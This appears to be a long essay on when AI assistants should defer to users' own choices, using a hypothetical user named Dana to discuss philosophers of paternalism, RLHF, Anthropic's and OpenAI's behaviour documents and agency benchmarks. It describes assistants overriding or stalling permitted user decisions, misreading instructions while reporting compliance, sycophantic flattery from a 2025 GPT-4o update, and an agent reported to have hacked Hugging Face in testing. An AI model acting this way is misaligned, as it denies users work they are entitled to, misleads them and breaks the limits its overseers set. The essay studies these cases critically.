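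Critics can also object that a strict rule is harmless only when Dana is right, and that she bears the harm when she is wrong, possibly for decades. This objection is strongest when the loss is enormous and permanent and the choice means little to the person making it, as with Arneson's young man. A limited exclusion would let an assistant act in his case while keeping it from blocking Dana's trip, which seems better than dropping the commitment altogether. It still wouldn't persuade Hanna, who would ask why a smaller loss should count for nothing. To answer him, a defender has to claim that it matters for Dana to decide what to do with her own savings, even when she decides badly.

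## Which choices should an AI respect, and where does deference fail?

Once Dana has decided something about her own affairs, the assistant doesn't count her own good as a reason for acting against the decision. To apply that commitment to her savings, it first has to establish that she has really made a decision and that the matter is hers to decide. She may have been drunk when she sent the message, or a swindler may have dictated it. Some of the $40,000 may belong to her brother. Even if she was sober and wrote the request herself, "a year abroad" leaves out most of what the assistant needs to know to book one.

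### When is a choice voluntary enough?

Anti-paternalists don't ask anyone to respect the choices of small children, or of people in a panic or heavily influenced by drugs. In his strict defence of anti-paternalism, the philosopher Joel Feinberg counted a choice as perfectly voluntary if the chooser is competent, nobody is coercing or subtly manipulating her, she isn't ignorant or mistaken, and no strong emotion or time pressure is distorting her judgment (Grill 2010, *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*). Hardly any choice meets all these conditions, so Feinberg protected choices that are "voluntary enough".

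Philosophers call interference with a choice that falls short of this standard soft paternalism, and most anti-paternalists accept it. Stopping Mill's man from crossing the unsafe bridge is an example, since he doesn't know that he is risking his life. Soft paternalism would also allow the assistant to hold back Dana's booking while she was drunk or wrongly believed that her employer would keep her job open.

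Feinberg insisted that nobody may judge how voluntary a choice is by how reasonable it is, because the doctrine exists to protect choices that aren't fully reasonable. An assistant would break this rule if it decided that Dana must be unwell because she wants to spend everything. The rule is hard to follow in practice because the assistant sees only messages and transactions, and a strange request is often the first evidence that something is wrong with the person making it.

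Grill makes Mill's bridge example harder. The person about to cross is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but she has miscalculated. We have studied the bridge more thoroughly and firmly believe it will collapse. Her choice is about as voluntary as choices get, so a strict anti-paternalist seems committed to letting her walk to her death. Grill finds this unreasonable because a tiny lapse in thinking can have disastrous results. An AI that knows more than its user could often face the same decision about whether to intervene.

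Feinberg's answer was to require a choice to be more voluntary as its risk rises, especially if the harm would be permanent. He wanted to spare people harm that they hadn't truly chosen. The woman at the bridge might then fail the standard, while people making smaller mistakes would be left alone. But Grill objects that a carefully planned suicide would need to be far more voluntary than a five-person game of Russian roulette, simply because it is more likely to kill. He thinks the kind of liberty at stake should matter more.

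### How the AI's own judgment returns

A standard that rises with the risk also brings back the forecast that the commitment was supposed to exclude. Suppose the assistant scores how voluntary a request is from 0 to 1, and protects the request only if the score reaches

t = 0.3 + 0.05G,

where G is how much better off it thinks Dana would be if it overrode her. Her request scores 0.6. If G is 5, the threshold is 0.55 and her request stands. If G is 8, the threshold is 0.7 and she loses the protection. The assistant then weighs the 8 against the 6 that her choice is worth, and blocks the trip. An assistant that simply weighed her choice against her good reached the same two verdicts in the earlier calculation. Her request was equally voluntary both times, and only the forecast changed. Had it scored 0.8, the assistant would have booked the trip in both cases, so the standard still protects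 careful decisions, but only until the forecast gets bad enough.

The philosopher Danny Scoccia reads Feinberg as holding that a voluntary choice is the one a person would make if she were perfectly informed, rational and capable. Grill points out that on this reading Feinberg would be helping people promote their values, by interfering or holding back, whichever works better, rather than protecting their freedom to lead their own lives. That is close to the aim of a preference-satisfying AI. Grill rejects the reading because it neglects Feinberg's commitment to personal sovereignty. But engineers could build Scoccia's version by accident if they trained an assistant to score choices by how closely they match what well-informed people choose. The score would also be the assistant's own estimate.

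They could reduce this risk with checks that don't depend on what Dana has chosen. The assistant might confirm that she has seen the forecast, that she can state what the trip will cost her, that nobody else is directing her, and that she makes the same request the next day. The woman at the bridge would pass checks like these and still fall, unless a warning persuaded her to turn back.

### The jump at the threshold

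Van Oosterum had doubts about a threshold for how much a person stands to lose, and Grill objects to one for how voluntary the choice is. He imagines that we could stop someone from killing herself. If her choice falls just below the threshold, saving her life counts in full, and we are overwhelmingly justified in stopping her. But one more small piece of information might put her choice over the threshold, and then saving her life would count for nothing and stopping her would be clearly wrong.

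With Dana's figures, the case for blocking the trip is 8 − 6 = 2 when her request scores just under 0.7, and 0 − 6 = −6 when it scores exactly 0.7. The jump is always G, so it is largest when the most is at stake. Grill doesn't think calling the line blurred helps. If the line exists but we don't know exactly where it falls, the doctrine is just harder to apply, and if there is no fact about where it falls, some moral questions have no answer.

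He advises anti-paternalists to let a person's own good count for more as her choice becomes less voluntary. If v is the score, the case for blocking could be

(1 − v) · G + T − D,

where T is the strength of reasons other than her own good and D the weight of her choice. This removes the jump. But with v at 0.7 and no other reasons in play, the assistant would block the trip whenever it put the gain above 20, so Dana's good is never fully excluded.

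Grill also considers young teenagers. Their freedom matters, but adults may sometimes coerce them for their own good, presumably after weighing that good against their freedom. If such weighing respects a 14-year-old's freedom well enough, he sees no reason why respecting an adult's freedom should require a rule that ignores the adult's good. Anyone who builds an assistant for a whole family will face this question, because its users will range from nearly competent to fully competent with no obvious break between them.

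Grill aims these arguments at anti-paternalism as a moral principle and sets practical reasons aside. He attributes similar jumps in the law to the need for efficiency and transparency. A rule for software that many people use is more like a law than an ideal principle, so designers can reasonably accept a jump in return for a rule that users can know in advance. This defence is practical and has the same limits as the earlier appeal to the assistant's errors.

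### Whose affairs are they?

A rule that excludes only Dana's own good as a reason to override her gives the assistant no guidance if she asks it to empty her brother's account. That case requires a second principle, such as Mill's harm principle, which allows interference to protect other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that a good AI assistant might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and might refuse if asked to harm others directly. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, think it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy the taste for risk of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes.

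The principle still needs an account of harm, because nearly everything Dana does affects somebody. Her trip will disappoint her mother, force her employer to find a replacement and leave her brother without the rent money she promised him. If all of these count as harm, the assistant will rarely have to defer to her. Chappell's proposal to ignore preferences about other people's lives excludes her mother's disappointment, but it doesn't settle her brother's claim, because he made plans that depend on her promise. Designers would have to decide which claims count, and could take much of the answer from property and contract law.

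They also couldn't implement the two commitments by ranking reasons in order of importance. Grill notes that for anti-paternalists, harm to others can outweigh a person's liberty, and serious harm to one person can outweigh minor harm to another. Yet harm to a person can never outweigh her own liberty. These rankings form a loop, so the assistant has to track whose good each reason concerns and whose choice it opposes.

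Grill's example of a dangerous stunt shows how awkward it can be to ignore risks to the person choosing. Suppose Dana wants the assistant to rent her a motorbike in Hanoi. Her choice has a weight of 6, the risk to pedestrians counts 5 against it, and the risk to her counts 2. Grill would add the two risks and refuse, since 7 is more than 6. An anti-paternalist would ignore the risk to Dana and rent her the bike. But Dana might agree that the risk to her counts 2 and that the assistant may consider it, and object only that the assistant exaggerates the danger to pedestrians. The anti-paternalist would then be discarding the one figure nobody disputes. This is a good objection to the principle, but it matters less for an assistant, because it arises only when the risk to others is almost enough to justify refusing.

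### A robot that waits for informed consent

An AI might avoid much of this judging by doing nothing until a person consents. In the online discussion about people who don't value autonomy, the researcher who proposed building in respect for it sketched a robot that acts only when it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences.

Suppose Dana buys one. It can sit in her house without violating any rule, because she put it there. It has to watch her to work out what she consents to, and it assumes she accepts this because the box carried prominent warnings. If it concludes that she doesn't understand that it is watching, it may shut itself off. It won't take commands until it is confident she has read the instruction booklet, which advises her to begin by giving it permission to discuss what her commands mean. Without that permission it can't ask questions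 or explain consequences, so it will often do nothing and not explain why. She can also invite it to talk about how they might work together. It will then ask what she likes and where she struggles, but it won't choose its questions to learn as much as possible about her values, because she hasn't agreed to that.

The robot also has to be careful about what it infers, since people reveal things they never wanted a machine to know. Dana's assistant, for example, predicted her regret from her bank records and several years of messages. A consent-based assistant wouldn't have made that prediction unless she had understood and accepted this use of them. Without the prediction, it couldn't have overridden her for the sake of her later self, but it couldn't have warned her either.

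Requiring explicit consent for everything would be impractical, because Dana would have to approve every movement of the robot's arm. If she takes cream in her coffee, she will want the robot to add it without asking each time. An explicit yes also isn't always enough, since she might give it under threat. So the robot must infer consent, and the sketch suggests that it should need more confidence when more is at stake. But then it has to judge how important each matter is to her.

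The robot also has to judge which consequences its user needs to understand. If she sends it out for bananas, its walk will slightly alter the weather and eventually change which cities hurricanes hit. Nobody thinks she must consent to that. But if the robot chose its route to cause storms that would wreck the economy, her request for bananas wouldn't count as consent. To draw the line between these cases, the robot needs a measure of how far an outcome departs from what she expected.

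The robot therefore has to know what Dana believes, to tell whether she is informed, and what she wants, to tell whether she consents. It must infer both from the behaviour of someone who makes mistakes, which is also what made her preferences hard to learn. The researcher admitted that the approach seems to face essentially all the same conceptual problems, if not more. Another participant thought consent might still be easier to learn than everything a person values, so a robot with a rough grasp of it would behave well, though not as usefully as possible. That seems a real advantage, because a robot that misjudges Dana's consent will usually leave something undone, whereas one that misjudges her values may do a great deal she never wanted.

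Requiring consent also fails in some cases. A robot that followed the rule strictly couldn't change a baby's nappy or take a struggling cat to the vet, and it could hardly get consent from everyone affected by a large decision. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that humans could not have dreamed of and that our concepts fit badly. People can't give informed consent to an option if nobody can understand it.

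### Instructions that leave things open

Most instructions are too vague to follow without some guess at what the person prefers. If Dana asks for "a year somewhere warm", her choice doesn't settle whether she goes to Lisbon or Hanoi. Let S be the set of plans that fit her instruction. A choice-respecting AI can pick

the plan a in S with the highest E[U(a)],

where E[U(a)] is its estimate of how well the plan serves her preferences. A preference-satisfying AI picks from every plan, including those outside S. The two can use exactly the same model of Dana, and differ only in whether her instruction limits the search.

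That limit depends on how the assistant interprets her words. Suppose she adds "if I can afford it". An assistant that expects her to regret the cost could decide that she can't afford twelve months, book three, and report that it followed her instruction. She can catch the misreading if the assistant tells her how it interpreted the request before it spends anything. It should also ask her when the plans in S differ in ways she would care about and the booking is hard to undo.

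Even a complete ranking of outcomes may not be enough for an AI to carry out a simple request. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at an old one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant, and both could certainly get one at the old. Nate tries the new one and Kate books the old one. An AI that maximised expected utility would send Kate to the new restaurant too, because a 50% chance of something worth more than twice as much has a higher expected utility. It would be right about how she values the dinners and about the odds, but it would make a choice she wouldn't have made.

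Attitudes to risk can also conflict within one person. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a client who prefers safe deposits to stocks in the short term, but is also cautious about having enough money when she retires. If Dana tells her assistant to keep the rest of her money safe, she could mean that she wants it protected from short-term losses or that she wants to have enough at 65. To defer to her, the assistant has to choose which kind of caution to follow.

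### When the assistant supplies the frame

When instructions are vague, an assistant can ask what the person wants. Deferring is harder when the answer depends on how the assistant asks. Suppose Dana picks three months if the assistant starts with the price of a flat, and twelve if it starts with a map of the route. The assistant can't decide which to show her first by following the rule "do what she chooses."

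London and Heidari (2023) say in *Beneficent Intelligence* that you deceive someone if you get her to choose what you prefer by controlling what she knows, for example by hiding an option or misrepresenting how feasible or valuable it is. By that standard, the assistant may not hide the long trip or exaggerate its cost. The standard doesn't clearly rule out an honest list with the short trips at the top, and any list has to put some trip first.

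Designers could require the assistant to order the options by a rule that ignores what it expects the user to pick, such as price or a setting she has saved. For large decisions, it could show her both presentations. If her answer changes, it can tell her so and ask her to decide with that in mind. Some people will still go back and forth. The assistant then has no settled choice to respect, but it can at least avoid deciding for them based on its own view of what is good for them.

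### Consent from someone with much less power

A capable assistant controls more than the frame. Ramana Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* warns that a stronger party can manipulate any sign of respect for someone's wishes. Kumar gives the example of babysitting a child. Most familiar cases of such control involve bad motives, as when colonisers claimed to be civilising people for their own good. Kumar thinks a difficult core of the problem would remain even if the stronger party meant well.

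The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that people may consent because they have no practical alternative, particularly in automated processes such as software installation. Suppose Dana's assistant pays her bills, stores her passwords and tracks all her appointments. If it asks for permission to manage her spending and can't work unless she agrees, she will probably agree, but that isn't good evidence that she wants it to manage her spending.

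Removing the power imbalance isn't always possible or desirable. One reader of *Consent across power differentials* pointed to children, elderly people in decline and people who are drunk, and argued that whoever looks after them has to accept the difference in power and take it into account. Another replied that a carer who removed the difference would be abandoning a duty. But Kumar was very wary of concluding that a morality of care is appropriate for less capable people. That caution makes sense for AI in particular, because if being less capable than the other party were enough to put someone in its care, more and more competent adults would come under AI's care as it improved. Whether Dana's choice is valid should therefore depend on whether she can understand her decision, not on how capable she is compared with her assistant.

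Because the assistant can influence any sign of consent that passes through it, some evidence of consent has to come from sources it can't influence. Dana could get a second opinion from an adviser the assistant can't contact, or keep her own bank login. Either would give her a way to disagree with the assistant, though she would still have less power than it does.

### Aligning an assistant to its role

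Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise aligning AI with preferences and propose aligning each system with the norms of its role instead. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

They think developers already do something like this under another name. The people who rate chatbot answers are usually judging how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, not reporting what they want for themselves. On this view, a model can learn the standard from the raters' preferences. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but that is a separate task from learning how to help someone with those preferences.

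Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or carry her preferences from one setting to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it doesn't claim to know which is better or try to optimise her life. It helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about the result. For Dana, who is choosing between a year of travel and financial security, this probably means giving her the forecast and then booking the flights if she chooses to travel.

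But they also think a good assistant understands a person's values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. If an assistant saw Dana's ten years of saving as an expression of her values, it could cite those values to stall her. The ideal therefore contains both original targets, and its supporters would have to say which prevails when the two conflict.

Human roles don't settle the question either. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. They distinguish an AI that represents its user, and should adopt her attitude to risk, from one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose makers can limit the risks it will take. Many employers' savings plans work like the second kind, offering a few portfolios, none made up entirely of stocks. Dana's assistant would book the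 year if it were her representative. As a tool with limits, it might refuse to commit all her savings at once, but she could still book the trip elsewhere.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to negotiate these norms, ideally on terms that no one affected could reasonably reject. Public norms have a clear advantage over a private estimate of Dana's preferences, because she can read them before she hands over her accounts. But they don't guarantee her freedom. A society that strongly believed people should save for old age might agree that a good assistant protects its users' savings. Dana could object that she reasonably rejects this norm, but the negotiators would then face the same argument about paternalism.

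### The capability account

London and Heidari give a more exact test of when helping someone becomes unjustified paternalism. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. London and Heidari treat a person's freedom as the set Q of lives open to her, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. An interaction that changes this set to Q′ must meet two conditions. It may not take away her last way of living above a basic minimum of things such as health, bodily integrity and control over her surroundings. And it may not leave her worse off by her own values:

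for every life b in M(Q, v), some life b′ in Q′ has v(b′) at least as good as v(b).

Here v scores a life separately on each of her goals. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and M(Q, v) contains the available lives that no other available life beats. Suppose Dana has two goals, adventure and security. The year abroad scores (9, 2), three months score (5, 6), and staying home scores (1, 9). None of these beats another. If the assistant blocks the year, no remaining life scores at least 9 for adventure, so the assistant violates the condition. It can't justify blocking the year by adding up the scores, because the model has no exchange rate between the goals. Finding her two equally reachable trips, which raised her score on the measure of human power, would satisfy the condition only if one of them scored at least as high as the year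 abroad on both goals.

Dana also doesn't lose freedom in this model when she uses up her options by spending her own money, because London and Heidari judge an interaction by the choices it leaves open before she decides. By contrast, the AI that tried to maximise her long-term power had a reason to deny her the option of spending everything.

The second condition depends on v, which represents Dana's well-informed, considered values as opposed to passing wants. An assistant that believed she really cared only about security could block the trip without violating this condition. London and Heidari add four tests that an interference with a competent adult must also pass. They illustrate the tests with two friends on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in conversation that he boards the downtown one, and his friend drags him off.

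| Test | The wrong train | Dana thinks her job is safe | Dana knows about her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper knows what the person would choose, by their own values, if informed | Yes | Perhaps | Disputed |
| The person is missing a fact that would change the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody can tell the person in time | Yes | No | No |
| The interference costs the person no more than the mistake risks | Yes | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

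All four tests must be met, so blocking Dana's trip fails in both versions. The third is especially hard for an assistant to pass, because Dana is usually talking to it when she makes the request. London and Heidari think that justified paternalism is rare, that estimates of other people's values are likely to be badly calibrated, and that designers should keep paternalism to a minimum. They don't intend their model for direct use in software, and it holds a person's values fixed, so it leaves out what Dana will want at 40.

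Dana's assistant might still get around the tests by treating her future regret as a fact she is missing. If it tells her about the forecast and she doesn't believe it, the assistant might conclude that she is still ignorant and that nobody can inform her in time. The second and third tests would then seem to permit what they were meant to prevent. To prevent this, designers would have to count her as informed once she has heard and understood the evidence, whether or not she accepts the assistant's conclusion.

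## What do present AI assistants aim at, and what do they do?

London and Heidari's tests are meant for designers who can decide what an assistant aims at. The companies behind today's chatbots control this only indirectly, by training a model on people's ratings of its replies and writing long documents about how it should behave. The ratings and documents can favor different behavior, and the finished model may not exactly match either.

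### What a rating measures

In the usual form of RLHF, developers turn raters' picks between two replies, A and B, into a score r for each reply, so that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose 100 raters see Dana's message with two possible replies. Reply A congratulates her on a brave decision. Reply B gives her the forecast and then offers to book. If 65 raters pick A, the difference in scores is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. Developers next train the model to give high-scoring replies without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal result is

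new odds of A over B = old odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / λ),

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either reply and λ is 0.2, it ends up giving A about 96% of the time, although 35 of the 100 raters preferred B.

Training on ratings aims at approval of a reply at the moment of rating. The score can't include later preferences, because no rater has spent the $40,000 or turned 40. It isn't a considered preference either, because a rater who sees only reply A may never learn what it left out. It also isn't a choice about anyone's life, because a paid rater is judging an answer to a stranger, and if Dana herself taps a thumbs-up, she is approving the reply, not authorising a payment. Approval is often a good guide to what people want, since broken code gets poor marks, but it is a worse guide when a reply is pleasant to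 read and its bad effects appear years later.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe methods like this as technically indifferent between value systems. They add that a model can also learn an internal goal that differs from the intended one but correlated with it during training.

Users can approve of responses that they would not prefer on reflection, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Before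 the release, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it.

The episode is mostly relevant to the preference target, because the developer followed measured approval to a result that it and many users then rejected. This is the company's own account of its mistake, and several things changed in the same update, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also doesn't estimate how many people acted on bad encouragement.

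A sycophantic assistant that tells Dana her plan is wonderful while expecting her to regret it hides its forecast from her. This makes her choice less informed and does nothing to satisfy her preferences, even though going along with whatever a user proposes can look like respect for the user's choices.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document written mainly for Claude to read. *Claude's Constitution* lists five things Claude should attend to when it helps a user. The first three are what the user wants right now, the goal behind the request, and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. The fourth is autonomy, which includes "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". The fifth is wellbeing, meaning the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate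 interests.

Anthropic's example for autonomy is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way, which is deference in the strict sense. The example for wellbeing is a user who says her boss will fire her unless the code works. Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to mention it. Anthropic wants this concern to come from care, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Both examples are easy, because mentioning stress doesn't stop the user from doing what she wants.

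Anthropic's passage on dependence is closer to the preference target. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a test of considered preference. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, so Claude should supply the code unless she has said she wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest. This reverses the default in Russell's shoelace example. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic asks Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

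When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude is instructed to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Her choice gets a lot of weight, but her welfare still counts, so Claude could refuse to help with Dana's trip if the forecast were bad enough.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement in Claude rather than impose rules. It makes exceptions where errors would be very serious, where Claude's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The last two conditions resemble the earlier arguments from error and abuse for a standing rule to follow Dana's decisions. So by Anthropic's own criteria, a user's decisions about her own affairs look like a fair candidate for a firmer rule.

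But Anthropic also has a reason against rules that doesn't appear in the philosophical debate. It thinks training Claude on even a narrow behaviour can change Claude's broader sense of what it is. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about them. A rule to carry out every self-regarding decision a user makes might similarly teach a model not to care how people's lives turn out. Whether it would is an empirical question, which the example about professional help doesn't test.

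Claude has something close to a strict duty to defer in matters of human control over AI. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. If Anthropic really does ask Claude to stop, Claude may say that it disagrees but should comply. Claude's respect for a user's authority over her savings rests on a weaker instruction to balance several considerations.

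Anthropic also asks Claude to respect the choices of "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude. It trusts operators more than users and asks Claude to let them make reasonable product decisions without explaining them. Suppose Dana's bank offered an assistant built on Claude and told it never to move more than half of a customer's savings in one day. Claude would probably follow that instruction, because a bank could plausibly have a legitimate reason for it. Dana could still go elsewhere, and operators can't remove some protections for users, but her control over her money would depend partly on her bank's decisions.

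### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The new version addresses the conflict between the two targets more directly than Anthropic's passages do. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the changes, quotes the central passage. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, because such a model fails in situations nobody foresaw. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement and risks paternalism. GPT, OpenAI's name for its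 models in the new text, should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and it can raise these with the user. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual view "as a decision the user has already made".

OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. GPT can point this out and help the user reflect. thezvi summarises the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. In Dana's case, the instruction lets the assistant predict that she would take three months if she were calm and informed, tell her so, and ask. It doesn't let the assistant book three months unless she agrees. The assistant uses the preferences it predicts to decide what to bring up, but follows the user's choice when it acts.

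OpenAI's smaller examples apply the same division of labour. If a user asks GPT to order chicken pad Thai for under $20, and GPT finds an old order confirmation in which she mentioned a severe peanut allergy, it should ask whether to add a note. OpenAI counts it as a bad response to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note quietly, even though the note could save the user's life. thezvi finds the case odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts. But it shows that OpenAI wants GPT to ask even when the answer seems obvious, partly because the user never told GPT about the allergy herself. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a user compares job offers, GPT may use a priority she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

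The strictest examples involve GPT acting on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip to London for which GPT must first propose limits, including a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. It may not exceed them even to serve the user's interests. If it found a refundable fare that brought the total to $4,100 but would probably save her $600 later, it should ask her before buying. An AI maximising her expected satisfaction would buy the ticket without asking, unless breaking the cap had some serious drawback. In another case, the user wants GPT to get a $150 change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. GPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether she wants to pay. This limit on her instruction is not meant for her own good,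 so it is compatible with anti-paternalism.

OpenAI also takes a position on Alice's problem, where an earlier instruction conflicts with a later one. A user asks GPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. If she says she wants it despite the earlier rule, GPT orders it. If she doesn't mention the rule, GPT asks her to confirm before ordering. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, GPT doesn't ask, because the rule was meant for impulse orders. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with rules they can't undo or can undo only with considerable effort. OpenAI's approach suits a designer who fears locking people in, but it is less useful to someone who would still give in after being asked once.

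Both companies mix the targets, though in different places:

| What the model should do | Developer | What this serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug the user's way after objecting | Anthropic | Her choice |
| Give weight to her long-term flourishing | Anthropic | Her later preferences, or her interests |
| Judge her reliance by what she would endorse on reflection | Anthropic | Her considered preferences |
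| Mention likely regret, then leave the decision to her | OpenAI | Her choice, informed by her considered preferences |
| Stay within agreed limits when exceeding them would help | OpenAI | Her choice |
| Learn her preferred style from feedback and context | OpenAI | Her revealed preferences |

The last row has a limit. Infobae reports that users can openly ask for answers from a particular point of view, but GPT shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision.

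thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a fair criticism here. A lava cake, a restaurant order and an angry email all involve brief regrets, and a quick question costs almost nothing. A forecast of misery that the user has heard and dismissed would show much better whether the prediction really counts for nothing once she has decided.

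### Flourishing as the aim

Some researchers want assistants to aim to do more than follow people's requests without causing harm. Laukkonen and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for "positive alignment", AI that actively supports human flourishing while remaining safe. They compare most existing alignment work to a psychology that studies only illness. Such work teaches a model what to avoid, but a model can avoid every listed harm and still flatter, distract and mislead people. They use "flourishing" to cover health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships, and what it consists of varies between cultures and individuals.

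Laukkonen and colleagues picture a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Failures such as manipulation and flattery are basins that a model can slide into, and today's rules are ridges that keep it out. A wide plain of behaviour that is merely not unsafe separates the ridges from anything really good. Positive alignment would add basins on the far side of the plain, so that training draws the model towards behaviour that helps people. They hope that this would prevent flattery before it appeared, instead of leaving developers to fix each fault after it had done damage. They support this mostly by analogy with psychology, where building up people's strengths has reduced psychiatric symptoms.

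This is a different target from both of those compared so far. If flourishing has content that doesn't depend on what a person wants, an AI serving it belongs in Gabriel's row for interests, and it could override Dana's considered preferences as well as her choice. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that positive alignment "risks morphing into paternalism" if a system has hidden beliefs about how to live, pushes users towards a few values and justifies the pushing as kindness. They also don't want systems to satisfy every preference whatever its merits. Their solution is to distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises the system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Some people may prefer a system that simply follows instructions, and they should be able to have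 one.

Consent works well for the first decision, because a coach that argues with Dana about the trip isn't imposing anything if she asked for a strict financial coach. Consent gives less guidance when she tells the coach to stop arguing and book. If her new instruction ends the arrangement, the coach is an adviser she can dismiss, and it respects her choices. If her earlier authorisation still holds, her decision in January overrides the one she is making now, as in Alice's case. Most users also never change the settings they are given. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month, so a very large number of people will have an assistant that pursues a default goal they never authorised.

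### What tests and transcripts show

Neither company claims that its models behave as its document describes. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and according to CNA, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. CNA also connects the update to growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent of that kind breaks limits in pursuit of its task, which is a serious failure to respect people's decisions. It isn't paternalism, because the agent wasn't protecting anyone from their own choices.

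HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well AI assistants support human agency. They used language models to write and check simulated user requests and to grade the assistants' answers. The grades cover six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. The researchers found that support for agency was low to moderate overall and differed greatly between developers. Anthropic's models had the best total score but the worst score for avoiding value manipulation. Models that were more capable or more heavily trained to follow instructions didn't consistently do better.

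The benchmark is mainly relevant to the choice target, though it measures something slightly different from whether an assistant obeys a decision. An assistant scores well on important decisions by handing them back to the user. Tom, who would be glad to have somebody else pick his pension fund, might reasonably find that annoying. An assistant could likewise score well on encouraging learning by teaching people who only wanted an answer. The tests also don't put the assistant in Dana's situation, with control of someone's money, a firm forecast of regret and an instruction it thinks is wrong, so a good score doesn't show that it would defer in that situation. Language models wrote the requests and graded the answers, which makes the test easy to repeat but may build in the grading models' assumptions about what supports a person's agency.

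In *Who's in Charge?*, published in early 2026 with Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to sort 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' picture of reality, leave them with value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over the study period. In some of these conversations Claude confirmed people's stories of persecution or delivered flat moral verdicts on partners and relatives. In others it wrote complete personal messages, which users seemed to send word for word.

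If the billion monthly users each had one conversation a month, and the same ceiling of one in a thousand applied to all assistants, there could be up to a million severe cases a month.

Users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with greater potential to disempower them. Approval fell below the normal level when the conversation showed signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but it stayed high when they had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. For value judgements and scripts, then, ratings after acting were lower than ratings at the time, as one would expect if a rating measures momentary approval. For false beliefs, later approval didn't reveal the problem either, just as Dana's later gratitude wouldn't prove much if her assistant had spent five years shaping it.

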